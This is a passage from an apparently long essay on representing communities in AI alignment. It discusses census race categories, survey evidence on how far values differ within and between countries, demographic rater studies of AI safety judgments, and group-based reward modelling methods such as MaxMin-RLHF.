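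Repeating the analysis can also miss how people who belong to both groups are treated. Suppose an employer accepts 12 of 20 applicants who marked only Asian, 4 of 20 who marked only Black, and none of 10 who marked both. If the ten count as Black, the acceptance rates are 60 per cent for Asian applicants and 13 per cent for Black applicants. If they count as Asian, the rates are 40 and 20 per cent. Both analyses show that Black applicants do worse, but neither shows that the employer rejected everyone who marked both. As with the women at General Motors, someone has to analyse the people in both groups separately.

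The bulletin partly allowed for this by having agencies report some combinations separately. These were four named combinations, such as Black and white, and any other that exceeded 1 per cent of the population under study. People in rarer combinations were grouped together. That group would usually include people who marked Black and Asian, so the figures could not show how employers treated them in particular.

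### The 2024 revision of the categories

The government revised the standard again in March 2024. The new version combines race and Hispanic ethnicity in one question, encourages people to mark all the options that apply, and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category (Office of Management and Budget, *OMB’s 2024 Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 Are Final*, 2024). The 1997 standard had defined people with those origins as white. An Egyptian American who answered as instructed was therefore counted in the largest group, and no later analysis of the race data could separate her from it.

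Combining the questions will also change who counts as belonging to several groups. Under the old standard, a Black woman from a Dominican family answered one question about being Hispanic and another about race, so she could be counted as Black alone. Under the new standard, the same woman can mark both Black and Hispanic in one question and be counted as having several identities.

The revised standard is in force, but the Office of Management and Budget has given agencies more time to adopt it. In September 2025 it confirmed that the standard's provisions still applied but moved two deadlines (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). In March 2026 it gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans, and changed nothing else (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). Agencies have until 28 September 2029 to make existing data collections comply, according to DCI Consulting's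 *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. For several years, two federal datasets may describe the same person differently, and a developer who combines them will have to check which standard each follows.

### Using these precedents for AI systems

These cases are better evidence of a rule's consequences than of how to represent a community's values. They show who won a seat, who could stand for election and how many people appeared in a census table. They do not measure whether Slovenia's Hungarian deputy shares the views of most Hungarians there, or whether Māori on the two electoral rolls want different things.

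These precedents do suggest that a developer should choose a rule to fit its use, since counting someone in several groups does no harm in a census table but gives that person extra weight in a vote. If the developer wants to give a small community more influence, the Venice Commission's conditions are a useful check, especially the requirement to look first for a measure that burdens other people less. The Bosnian cases show that a list of groups drawn up for good reasons to settle one dispute can go on excluding people long after the dispute has changed.

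But New Zealand can let people choose a roll because it has a register of voters and can stop anyone from voting on both. AI companies usually can't do this because they know little about most of their users, and a company that followed the all-affected principle would also have to find people who never use its product. Registering users' ethnicity or religion would carry the dangers that the Venice Commission describes, without the legal protection that it considers necessary for people who declare themselves.

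Governments are also accountable for their categories in ways that companies often are not. Sejdić and Finci could read the rule that excluded them and challenge it before judges with authority over the state. A person whose community is missing from a model's training data may not know that anyone drew up a list of communities. A company could let people challenge its list, as Mushkani recommends, but unless a law required it to act on complaints, the company would still decide whether to change the list.

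## How far values follow group lines in surveys and rater studies

A developer who sorts people by nationality or race to represent their values is assuming that values differ between those groups. A census can count the people who call themselves Hungarian or Black, but it doesn't show whether they value the same things. Surveys can test the assumption by comparing the members of a group with one another and with everyone else.

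### Dividing variance between and within groups

Suppose eight people, two farmers and two nurses from each of countries A and B, rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10.

| | Farmers | Nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 5 |
| Country B | 4, 6 | 8, 10 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Variance measures how widely the scores spread. We subtract the overall average of 6 from each score, square the results and average them, which gives a total variance of 6. We then repeat the calculation with each person's score replaced by her country's average. Both countries' averages are 1 away from 6, so the variance between countries is 1. The remaining 5 is the variance within countries, which is the average squared distance between a person's score and her own country's average. Country therefore accounts for one-sixth of the variance, or about 17 per cent.

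If we group the same people's answers by occupation, the averages are 4 and 8, each 2 away from the overall average of 6. The variance between occupations is 4, or 67 per cent of the total. Occupation is a much better guide to these answers than country is.

A small share means that we learn little about a person's score from knowing her country, even if the countries' averages differ. B's average is two points higher than A's, but if we pair each person in A with each person in B, the one in B scores higher in ten of the 16 pairs, lower in three and the same in three.

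The share of variance that country accounts for also doesn't measure how strongly people disagree. If every score moved halfway towards 6, the differences between people's scores would halve, but country would still account for 17 per cent of the variance.

### How little of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that measured values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples, with 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People everywhere tended to rate values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships as highly important. Only conformity showed the pattern expected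 if people in the same country shared a distinctive culture.

They also ruled out two other explanations for these results. People might rate themselves by comparison with their compatriots, which would hide differences between countries, or they might use rating scales differently.

Smith and Bond (2019) report in *Cultures and Persons* that differences between nations account for 6 to 26 per cent of the variance in Schwartz's data, depending on the type of value. Even at 26 per cent, almost three-quarters of the variance is among people in the same nation.

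Much research on culture uses a different set of values, which the psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed in 1980. *Power distance* is how far people accept inequalities of power, and *individualism* is how far they act as individuals instead of as members of groups. *Masculinity* is his name for valuing competition and success over care and quality of life, and *uncertainty avoidance* is discomfort with unclear situations. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of these values in 32 countries and regions. Differences between countries accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of the variance, and differences within countries accounted for the rest.

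These figures probably overstate how much country matters to individuals. Taras and colleagues had only the average for each sample, such as a group of students or managers, and averaging removes many of the differences between people. They cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's survey in which country explained only 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in answers, and Hofstede put the figure at 4.2 per cent. These lower figures are for answers to single questions, which also vary more by chance than scores based on several questions.

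One argument for representing cultural communities is that people in the same country largely agree on values and that countries differ. Fischer and Schwartz's results support the first claim, but people in other countries share much of what compatriots agree on. A developer who represented each country by its highest-ranked values might end up with much the same list for many countries.

### Whether other groupings do better

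Another attribute might be a better guide to people's values than country. Taras and colleagues compared country with occupation, social class, education, age, gender and several other attributes. They found that seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Age and gender explained very little of the variance in any of the four values.

Country and occupation are hard to compare because there were 32 countries and regions but only seven occupational categories, and dividing people into more groups generally explains more variance. For masculinity, country accounted for 18.5 per cent of the variance and occupation for 12.8 per cent. Taras and colleagues therefore also used the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them and adjusts for the numbers of groups and samples. On this measure, occupation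 was higher, at 18.3 against 6.2 for country. The adjustment matters more to a developer who can represent only a few groups than to one who can represent every country.

They also sorted samples by national conditions such as economic freedom and corruption, and most of these seemed to separate values better than country did. This is odd because, if each country stays in one category, grouping countries cannot explain more of the variance in the same data than treating them separately. Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They merged some countries into regions, such as the Arab countries, and matched national conditions to the period of each study, so one country could appear in several categories.

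Taras and colleagues also used *latent class analysis*, which looks for groups of people with similar values instead of starting from a list of groups. They found between four and eight groups, depending on the value. For individualism there were four, running roughly from poorer and more collectivist people to richer and more individualist ones. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work-related values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away, but add that this similarity would not extend to language, food or traditions.

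Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, came to a different conclusion about countries. They used individual answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries and compared groups on 22 measures, including values, trust and moral attitudes. For each pair of groups they calculated how far the two sets of answers overlapped. If both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, the overlap is

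2Φ(−d/2)

where *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large, but two groups that far apart still overlap by 69 per cent.

| Grouping | Average overlap | Lowest overlap | Measure with the lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
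| Country | 84% | 6% | Whether acts such as abortion and homosexuality are justifiable |
| Religion | about 90% | 66% | Whether violence such as a man beating his wife is justifiable |
| Income | 96% | 79% | Left–right politics |
| Education | 96% | 74% | Whether acts such as abortion and homosexuality are justifiable |
| Age | 96% | 65% | The importance of excitement and adventure |
| Gender | 97% | 90% | The importance of excitement and adventure |

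Answers overlapped less between countries than between any other kind of group, and Hanel and colleagues say this challenges the claim that social class divides people more than nationality does. But they did not test occupation, which was the personal attribute most closely tied to values in Taras and colleagues' study. Hanel and colleagues also asked about sexual morality and domestic violence, which are not among Hofstede's four values. Both studies found that men and women, and people of different ages, give very similar answers on most questions.

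The best way to group people depends on what a developer is asking about. When people rated how justifiable acts such as abortion and homosexuality are on a ten-point scale, the average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands. A model that gave the average of the two would suit few people in either country. On most other questions, grouping people by country would show much smaller differences in their answers.

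Charts can make group differences look bigger than they are. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two invented groups that overlapped by 80 per cent. Those who saw two overlapping bell curves judged the groups 78 per cent similar on average, while those who saw a bar chart of the averages with a truncated vertical axis judged them 65 per cent similar.

### Why regions still cluster by nation

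Michael Minkov and Hofstede defended the concept of national culture by comparing regions instead of individuals. *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012) tested whether regions of the same country resemble one another more than they resemble regions abroad, as they should if national culture matters. It used World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. When grouped by the similarity of their average answers, the regions tended to form distinct national clusters. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013) extended the method to Europe.

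This is compatible with the finding that most of the variance is within countries. Suppose countries A and B each have ten regions, and a survey reaches 100 people in every region. Individual scores have a variance of 5 within each country, as before, and all regions in a country have the same true average. The average of 100 people then has a variance of 5/100, or 0.05. Nearly all the regions in A will have averages between 4.6 and 5.4, and nearly all those in B between 6.6 and 7.4, so a clustering method would easily separate the two countries.

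Country would account for 95 per cent of the variance among regional averages (1 out of 1.05), but still only 17 per cent of the variance among people. People within each region still disagree, but their differences mostly cancel out in the region's average. Using several questions at once can make the clusters even clearer.

National averages are useful for some purposes. Smith and Bond cite an earlier review that found 87 significant relationships between nations' individualism scores and other facts about those nations. They interpret such scores as signs of underlying conditions, such as schools, laws and family structures, which can differ between countries even if people within each country disagree about values. They warn that one cannot predict what an individual will do from a nation's score. Inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups is known as the *ecological fallacy*.

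Finding national clusters also doesn't show that nations are the only units worth recognising. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* proposes that regions count as cultural units if their averages differ along a dimension already known from comparisons of nations, and if that dimension has similar causes and consequences among regions. The paper tested this with answers from 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia. The regions met these criteria. They differed in individualism, and those differences were linked to differences in wealth, as they are among nations.

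Both methods start from government-drawn areas. If a linguistic minority makes up a tenth of every region in a country, its views will move every regional average by about the same amount, and no cluster will correspond to it. A study could find perfect national clusters even if every country had a minority like this.

A developer can reasonably use national averages to describe how two countries differ, but they are a poor basis for guessing what an individual user from either country wants.

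### Who finds a chatbot's answers unsafe

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked many people whether a chatbot's side of a conversation was safe, whereas general surveys of values don't ask people to judge AI systems. Between 60 and 70 raters from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. In a second set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Developers often collect only a few ratings for each answer, too few to compare groups.

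Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* to test whether combinations of attributes matter. Hanel and colleagues had compared people by one attribute at a time, which can't show whether combinations matter. Suppose women are 5 percentage points more likely than men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian raters are 5 points more likely than white raters. If the two differences add up, South Asian women should be 10 points more likely than white men to call it unsafe. If the actual gap is 25 points, the combination matters beyond the separate effects of gender and ethnicity.

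One analysis covered 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, using the kind of multilevel model that survey researchers combine with poststratification. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. The severity of the harm in a conversation affected raters of every ethnicity, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to it. Education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters.

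These results support Crenshaw's argument that examining race and sex separately can miss what happens to people in both groups, though they concern opinions and hers concerned employment decisions. But some of the groups are very small. Dividing 123 people by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups gives 30 groups averaging about four people each. In a group of four, one person changing her mind about whether a conversation is unsafe would move the share calling it unsafe by 25 percentage points.

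Asking each person to rate more conversations does not solve this, because it gives a better picture of those people but not of the wider group they represent. If four people each rate 350 conversations, they produce 1,400 ratings, but one unusually strict person still affects a quarter of them. As in the Welsh town, the multilevel model may also treat real agreement within a small group as chance.

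Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to images in *Whose View of Safety?*, which introduced the DIVE dataset. They recruited raters to cover combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and collected many judgments of images that AI systems produced from 1,000 written prompts. Groups differed significantly in what they considered harmful, and the differences depended on the content of the image. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that demographic attributes are a useful stand-in for differing views of image safety.

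That conclusion needs some care because a statistically significant difference can still be small. Estimates for any one group also remain very uncertain unless many of its members take part. If 20 people from one combination of attributes see an image and half of them call it harmful, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The true figure for the group could plausibly be from 28 to 72 per cent. As with the chatbot ratings, recruiting more people would help more than showing the same 20 people more images.

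### What raters can choose between

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about 15,000 in all, which answers they preferred from an AI assistant. People's preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

This finding concerns how much people vary in total, not how much of that variation follows national lines. Suppose half the people in each of the five countries prefer a traditional answer and half prefer a secular one. Models that all gave the secular answer would vary far less than people do, even though opinion would be split the same way in every country. That would be a good reason to offer more varied answers, but no reason to offer a different one in each country.

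Developers usually collect preferences by asking raters to compare answers that were all written by a model. Zhang and colleagues also found that these answers tend to be alike, so a religious rater and a secular one may pick the same answer because neither was offered what she wants. Methods that learn from these choices did poorly at recovering people's preferences, even along two of the main dimensions on which values differ around the world. Prompting the model to write deliberately different answers improved the results considerably.

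The Community Alignment dataset, which was then built with this approach, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the same five countries. Earlier studies that found little difference between groups may have done so partly because raters were choosing between similar options. Before merging two communities because they seem to agree, a developer should therefore check which options the raters were given.

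### Grouping people by their values

A developer could also group people by what they say they value instead of by demographic attributes. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. Those ratings were the best predictor of the person's other ratings, followed by the written profiles and then demographic attributes. Grouping people with similar profiles also explained the variation among raters better than the most predictive demographic grouping did.

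The comparison gives the profiles an advantage, because each one is based on the person's own ratings on similar tasks, while age and ethnicity are not. It still shows that demographic groups leave out much of what distinguishes people. But a profile requires answers from the person it describes, so it can't represent anyone the developer never asked. Developers can at least use ethnic or linguistic categories to see that some people are missing from the sample.

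Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define a reference population and check how well a model serves it, without assuming that everyone with the same label has the same view. They note that a label's meaning can change from one survey to another. A model that reacts strongly to a label may also exaggerate how much groups differ. If told that a user is 70, for example, it might give a much more cautious answer than most 70-year-olds would choose.

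### Groups that matter even when their answers don't differ

In the study by Hanel and colleagues, men's and women's answers overlapped by an average of 97 per cent. Women still need a vote despite this similarity, because they have a claim to take part in decisions that bind them, whether or not their participation would change the result.

A group can also have ordinary values but unusual needs. Deaf people may care about privacy and family as much as everyone else, yet a voice assistant that works only by speech is of little use to many of them. Testing whether the assistant works for them would immediately show a reason to treat them as a separate community, which a survey of values would miss.

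Two groups can have the same average rating but different opinions. If four people in one group all rate a rule 5 out of 10, and in another group two rate it 0 and two rate it 10, both groups average 5. Merging them because their averages match would hide the sharp disagreement within the second group. Two groups can also give the same answer for different reasons, and then disagree when circumstances change. One might oppose an AI system in schools because it makes mistakes, while another opposes it because children should learn from people. A more accurate system would satisfy only the first group.

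A difference in average answers doesn't by itself give a group a claim to representation. Early risers and night owls might disagree about when a phone should silence its notifications, but a setting each person can change would deal with that.

Surveys can also miss what matters to a group because nobody thought to ask about it. A questionnaire on trust and tradition doesn't show whether Welsh speakers think a chatbot should correct their dialect. Mushkani wants people to have the power to contest a survey's categories, but a person could answer every question and still have no way to object that the survey put her in the wrong group. Mushkani also warns against treating a refusal to answer as merely missing data, since refusing may be a person's only way to reject the question.

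## What happens when models are trained or tested by group

Surveys can show that two groups answer differently, but not how much of that difference remains in a model trained on their answers. To measure this, researchers train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and compare how the copies behave. Other researchers describe a group to a finished model and check whether it answers as the group's members would.

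### Training a model on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated every answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The chatbot had no safety filtering, and for some answers it was given an instruction, such as to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

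Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better-rated answer in a pair without training a separate reward model. Each group supplied the same number of ratings. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored their answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each was emotionally aware.

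| Groups compared | Quality scored | First group's models minus second group's |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Models trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred than models trained on conservatives' ratings. This difference is small but statistically significant. The effects of training were also specific to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

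The result for Black raters is hard to interpret. Black participants tended to find the original answers more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. GPT-4o-mini scored every model using the same definition of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 per cent agreement, but this comparison didn't measure which model Black users would prefer. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but members of a group would have to judge the trained models to show that training on their ratings serves them better.

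Raters within each group were also far from unanimous. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 for both women and men. A model trained on "women's ratings" therefore learns from many women who disagree with one another.

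Each comparison used one attribute, so a liberal White woman could contribute to three of the six groups. This doesn't count her twice, because nobody combined the resulting models. But it makes the cause of a difference between models less certain. If the White raters included more liberals than the Black raters, politics could explain part of the gap between their models, and giving each group the same number of ratings would not prevent that.

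The ethnic comparison left out the 209 of 1,095 participants who were in neither group, including everyone who identified as Asian, mixed or Hispanic. The experiment also included no model trained on a combined group such as Black women. The 138 Black participants each gave five ratings of emotional awareness, 690 in total, and a model for Black women might have had about half of those.

### Keeping the disagreement among raters

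Ali and colleagues also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they handled disagreement:

| Ratings kept for training | Change in toxicity from the original model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Using every rating instead of just the majority's lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between the women's and men's models. This suggests that how developers handle disagreement among raters can matter more than which group they choose.

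Some of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers. A majority vote leaves one rating per answer, and requiring unanimity discards most of the answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. An average can reflect a minority's view that a majority vote leaves out. If two people are neutral about whether an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees that it is, the majority's rating is neutral, but the average, rounded to the nearest category, is "agree".

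A developer can avoid this kind of erasure without listing any groups, but that does not guarantee that the trained model represents minorities well. Keeping a lone objector's rating tends to make a model less toxic, while keeping the rating of a lone person who sees no harm would tend to make it more toxic. A low toxicity score therefore cannot show whether both had a fair influence.

### Fitting the total and missing both groups

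Pooling everyone's ratings can also conceal a split between groups. Suppose raters compare two answers, one of which contains a religious reference. Half the raters choose that answer 90 per cent of the time, and the other half choose it 10 per cent of the time. Each answer wins half of the comparisons overall, so a single reward model gives them equal scores. Those scores correctly predict the overall 50 per cent split but are off by 40 percentage points for each group. The totals would be the same if no rater had a preference, so collecting more pooled ratings would not reveal the split.

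*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, demonstrates this with a simulation. It creates two groups with opposed preferences about five features of an answer, then fits one model to their pooled comparisons. The fitted model is almost indifferent to all five features. Its mean squared error is 0.008 overall, a typical error of roughly 9 percentage points, but between 0.06 and 0.07 within the groups, a typical error of roughly 25 points. In a second test, the error within groups rose from 1.08 to 4.32 times the overall error as the groups' preferences moved apart.

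The simulated groups disagree by design, whereas Hanel and colleagues found that real groups give largely overlapping answers to most questions, so the problem should be worst on the few questions that divide people sharply. Recording which rater made each choice would help, because someone who picks the religious answer nine times out of ten is clearly not indifferent. The position paper recommends that developers disclose the make-up of the groups, the results within each, the gap between those results and the total, and how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mix of groups. Developers would need a list of groups to do this.

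In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that a reward model can predict a group's choices less accurately when that group is a small minority of the raters. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and trained one reward model on both. With equal numbers in each group, the model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the first group's choices but only 42 per cent of the second's, which is worse than chance.

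Whether a developer notices a failure depends on how the test weights the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell from 69 to 57 per cent, which is the plain average of the two groups' figures. Accuracy weighted by group size would have been 69 per cent both times. Equal weights can therefore help developers find a failure even when they would be a poor way to combine people's values.

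*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the scores of reward models that developers already use with the opinions of social and demographic groups, and found that these models also consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others'. Different reward models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Switching to another reward model may therefore improve or worsen the match for every group while leaving mostly the same groups ranked lowest.

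### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' proposed remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly find the group that the current language model serves worst and adjust the language model to serve that group better. The aim is to make the lowest group score as high as possible.

One method sorts raters into groups without needing to know in advance who belongs to which. It starts with a chosen number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, sorts the raters again, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated raters in two groups, it had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had created the two groups themselves and set the number of reward models to two. The method also puts each rater in only one group, even if she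 is a nurse who agrees with one group about religion and another about language.

On one dataset, the trained model served the minority much better than ordinary training did, without serving the majority worse. An automated judge preferred its answers to the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's. Ordinary training with a ten-to-one majority gave 55 and 45 per cent.

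Chakraborty and colleagues base their aim on an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which they describe as maximising the lowest utility of any *individual*. Their method applies the rule to groups, so the result depends on which groups are listed. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models for 100 people. Of these, 30 speak Welsh and 30 are Catholic, with ten people counted in both groups, and the other 50 are in neither. The table shows how many people in each group find each model's answers acceptable.

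| Group | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh speakers | 30 | 70% | 60% |
| Catholics | 30 | 70% | 60% |
| Neither | 50 | 80% | 60% |
| *Lowest of these three* | | *70%* | *60%* |
| Welsh-speaking Catholics | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| *Lowest of all four* | | *30%* | *60%* |

With three groups on the list, the developer picks model A, because its worst group result is 70 per cent. Adding Welsh-speaking Catholics, the intersection, as a fourth group lowers A's worst result to 30 per cent, so the developer picks model B instead, though nobody's opinion has changed. Switching to B gives acceptable answers to three more of the ten Welsh-speaking Catholics, but to 22 fewer of the other 90 people.

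The trade-off may be justified if the failures are serious, such as model A insulting Welsh-speaking Catholics, but it is harder to defend if they merely dislike its tone. The rule can't distinguish these cases unless the scores reflect how serious each failure is.

Group size makes no difference to the rule either. *MPO* (2025), a later paper on mixing preferences, notes that the rule is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the groups' scores, with the weights chosen to make that average as low as possible. For model A in the table, all the weight goes to the ten Welsh-speaking Catholics.

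Judging a model by its lowest group score prevents one kind of double counting. Listing the same group twice, or splitting it into two halves with the same score, leaves the lowest score unchanged. If all groups counted equally, either change would increase the group's influence. Belonging to three groups gives a person no extra influence unless one of them is the worst off. However, a group that isn't on the list has no protection.

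A very long list of groups creates a different problem, because some groups can appear badly served by chance. If a model satisfies 60 per cent of people in every group and a developer tests it on ten people from each of 20 groups, there is about a two-in-three chance that three or fewer of the ten will be satisfied in at least one group. The developer would then retrain the model to fix a failure that doesn't exist. Subgroup fairness reduces this risk by giving small groups less weight.

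The groups' scores also have to be comparable. A reward model learned from comparisons only shows which answers a group prefers and by how much. Adding five points to all of one group's scores would not change any of its predicted choices, but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The table avoids this problem by using the share of people who find an answer acceptable, although people can also have different standards for what is acceptable.

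### Reddit forums as communities

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested models on 6,919 forums from Reddit, a website where users post comments and vote them up or down. The language model GPT-4o wrote a profile of each forum's values from its 50 most popular posts and described how people talked in individual discussions. Lin and Wei then gave 17 models, including GPT-4o, four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Best result |
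|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Choose the comment that a forum would prefer | 40% correct |
| Preference distribution prediction | Estimate how the forum's approval divides among several comments | Rank correlation of 0.17 |
| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply that fits the forum's values and style | Ranked only against other models |
| Community identification | Work out which forum produced a pattern of votes | 84% correct |

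With four comments to choose from on average, guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time on the first task. On the second, a correlation of 1 would mean that a model put the comments in the same order as the forum, and 0 that its order was unrelated to the forum's. DeepSeek-R1's estimated shares were the closest to the real ones, but its correlation was only 0.01. A model can get close to the real shares without ordering the comments correctly if it gives every comment nearly the same share, much as the simulated reward model fitted a divided public by scoring the options equally.

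The high score on the last task is weak evidence that models know what each group values. When Lin and Wei repeated the task without showing the models how the votes divided, GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy and still identified the forum about 78 per cent of the time. It could presumably tell gardeners from programmers by what they were discussing.

Accuracy was much lower for forums with few subscribers. The models' training data probably included less text from those forums, but votes are also less reliable when few people cast them. The benchmark has 12,149 test items, fewer than two per forum, so it can compare large forums with small ones but gives little information about any particular forum. None of the models is newer than 2025, and current ones may do better.

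It is also somewhat unclear whose preferences the votes record. Both regulars and visitors can vote, and someone who votes in ten forums helps define what ten communities prefer. Reddit publishes each comment's net score but not who voted, so Lin and Wei had to estimate upvotes and downvotes and could not identify people who voted in several forums.

One study tested whether a model could predict a person's answers to a social survey from her group memberships. The model received one attribute at a time, such as religion or social status, and then a profile that combined them. Its predictions were most accurate with the combined profile. Religion was especially useful for questions about citizenship, and status for questions about the role of government. Predictions from a single attribute matched those from the combined profile less than half the time.

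This fits Simmel's picture of a person located by several social circles, and counts against assigning everyone to one main community. It doesn't establish Crenshaw's claim that combinations have effects of their own, because a profile with more facts should predict better even if each fact has a separate effect.

### Asking a model to speak for a group

Some developers ask a model to answer as a member of a group would, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities in the United States, including Black women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and collected 100 answers from each source to open questions about topics such as immigration and life in American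 society.

All four models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and by nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. People's answers were more varied, and one person reported using both "he" and "they".

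The models also tended to answer some questions as an outsider imitating the group would. Wang and colleagues had people write as members of groups they didn't belong to, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members wrote. When the models answered as people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons about life in America. For example, one GPT-4 answer about immigration focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect was much weaker for narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic.

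Wang and colleagues attribute both problems to training. Text that mentions an identity is often written by people outside the group, and training rewards the most likely continuation, which favours the typical view. Making GPT-4's word choice more random made its answers incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name often brought the answers closer to what members of the group wrote, but differences remained.

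These figures come from 2023 models and may not hold for newer ones, though Zhang and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in 2025. Flattening also makes it riskier to aggregate views by group. If a tenth of Catholics want women priests and a simulated Catholic panel leaves that view out, it is lost before anyone decides how much weight Catholics should have. Adding more groups would not restore it if the model flattens each of them too, as it did with Black women.

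### Changing the groups

Almost all of these experiments start from a list of groups, or at least a fixed number of groups, and measure how well a model serves them. Few test whether a different list would have produced a different model.

To get varied answers to questions such as what might go wrong with a new app, Wang and colleagues gave four models several kinds of persona. Randomly chosen personas, with details such as a cat's name or a favourite meal, produced the most variety in three of the models. In the fourth, personality types and star signs did well. Demographic identities were not needed to get the widest range of answers, so an increase in variety after adding demographic groups is weak evidence that the groups correspond to real differences in values.

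Random groups would provide a similar check on training. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines side effects of training models to match a group's opinions. It acknowledges that patterns linked to demographic labels could come from other properties of the data. One group's members might, for instance, disagree more among themselves or start further from the model's existing answers. As an example of a comparison, the paper mentions pseudo-groups made by dividing respondents at random. If models trained on random groups differed as much as models trained on liberals and conservatives, the political labels would explain little of the difference.

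In the same study, the researchers dropped some groups and merged others so that each remaining group was large enough to have a stable most common answer. They point out that a reader of the list sees 13 groups but not the respondents who fit none of them.

Wu and colleagues vary the groups more directly, comparing their full method with versions that have no demographic groups, only one perspective for each group, or the same attributes for every question. This tests whether grouping helps predict how a whole population answers a survey, but it does not test whether people in the smaller groups would be better off with a model built that way.

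Other researchers try to do without groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that small clusters of raters supply too little data, while large ones can hide differences among their members. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each rater as a mixture of several basic reward functions, with weights that add up to one. A nurse's preferences might be 60 per cent one function and 40 per cent another. These weights resemble membership weights, but they come from her choices, and the functions need not correspond to any community she would recognise. Someone still has to choose the number of functions, and if there are too few, no mixture will fit a rater with an unusual combination of views.

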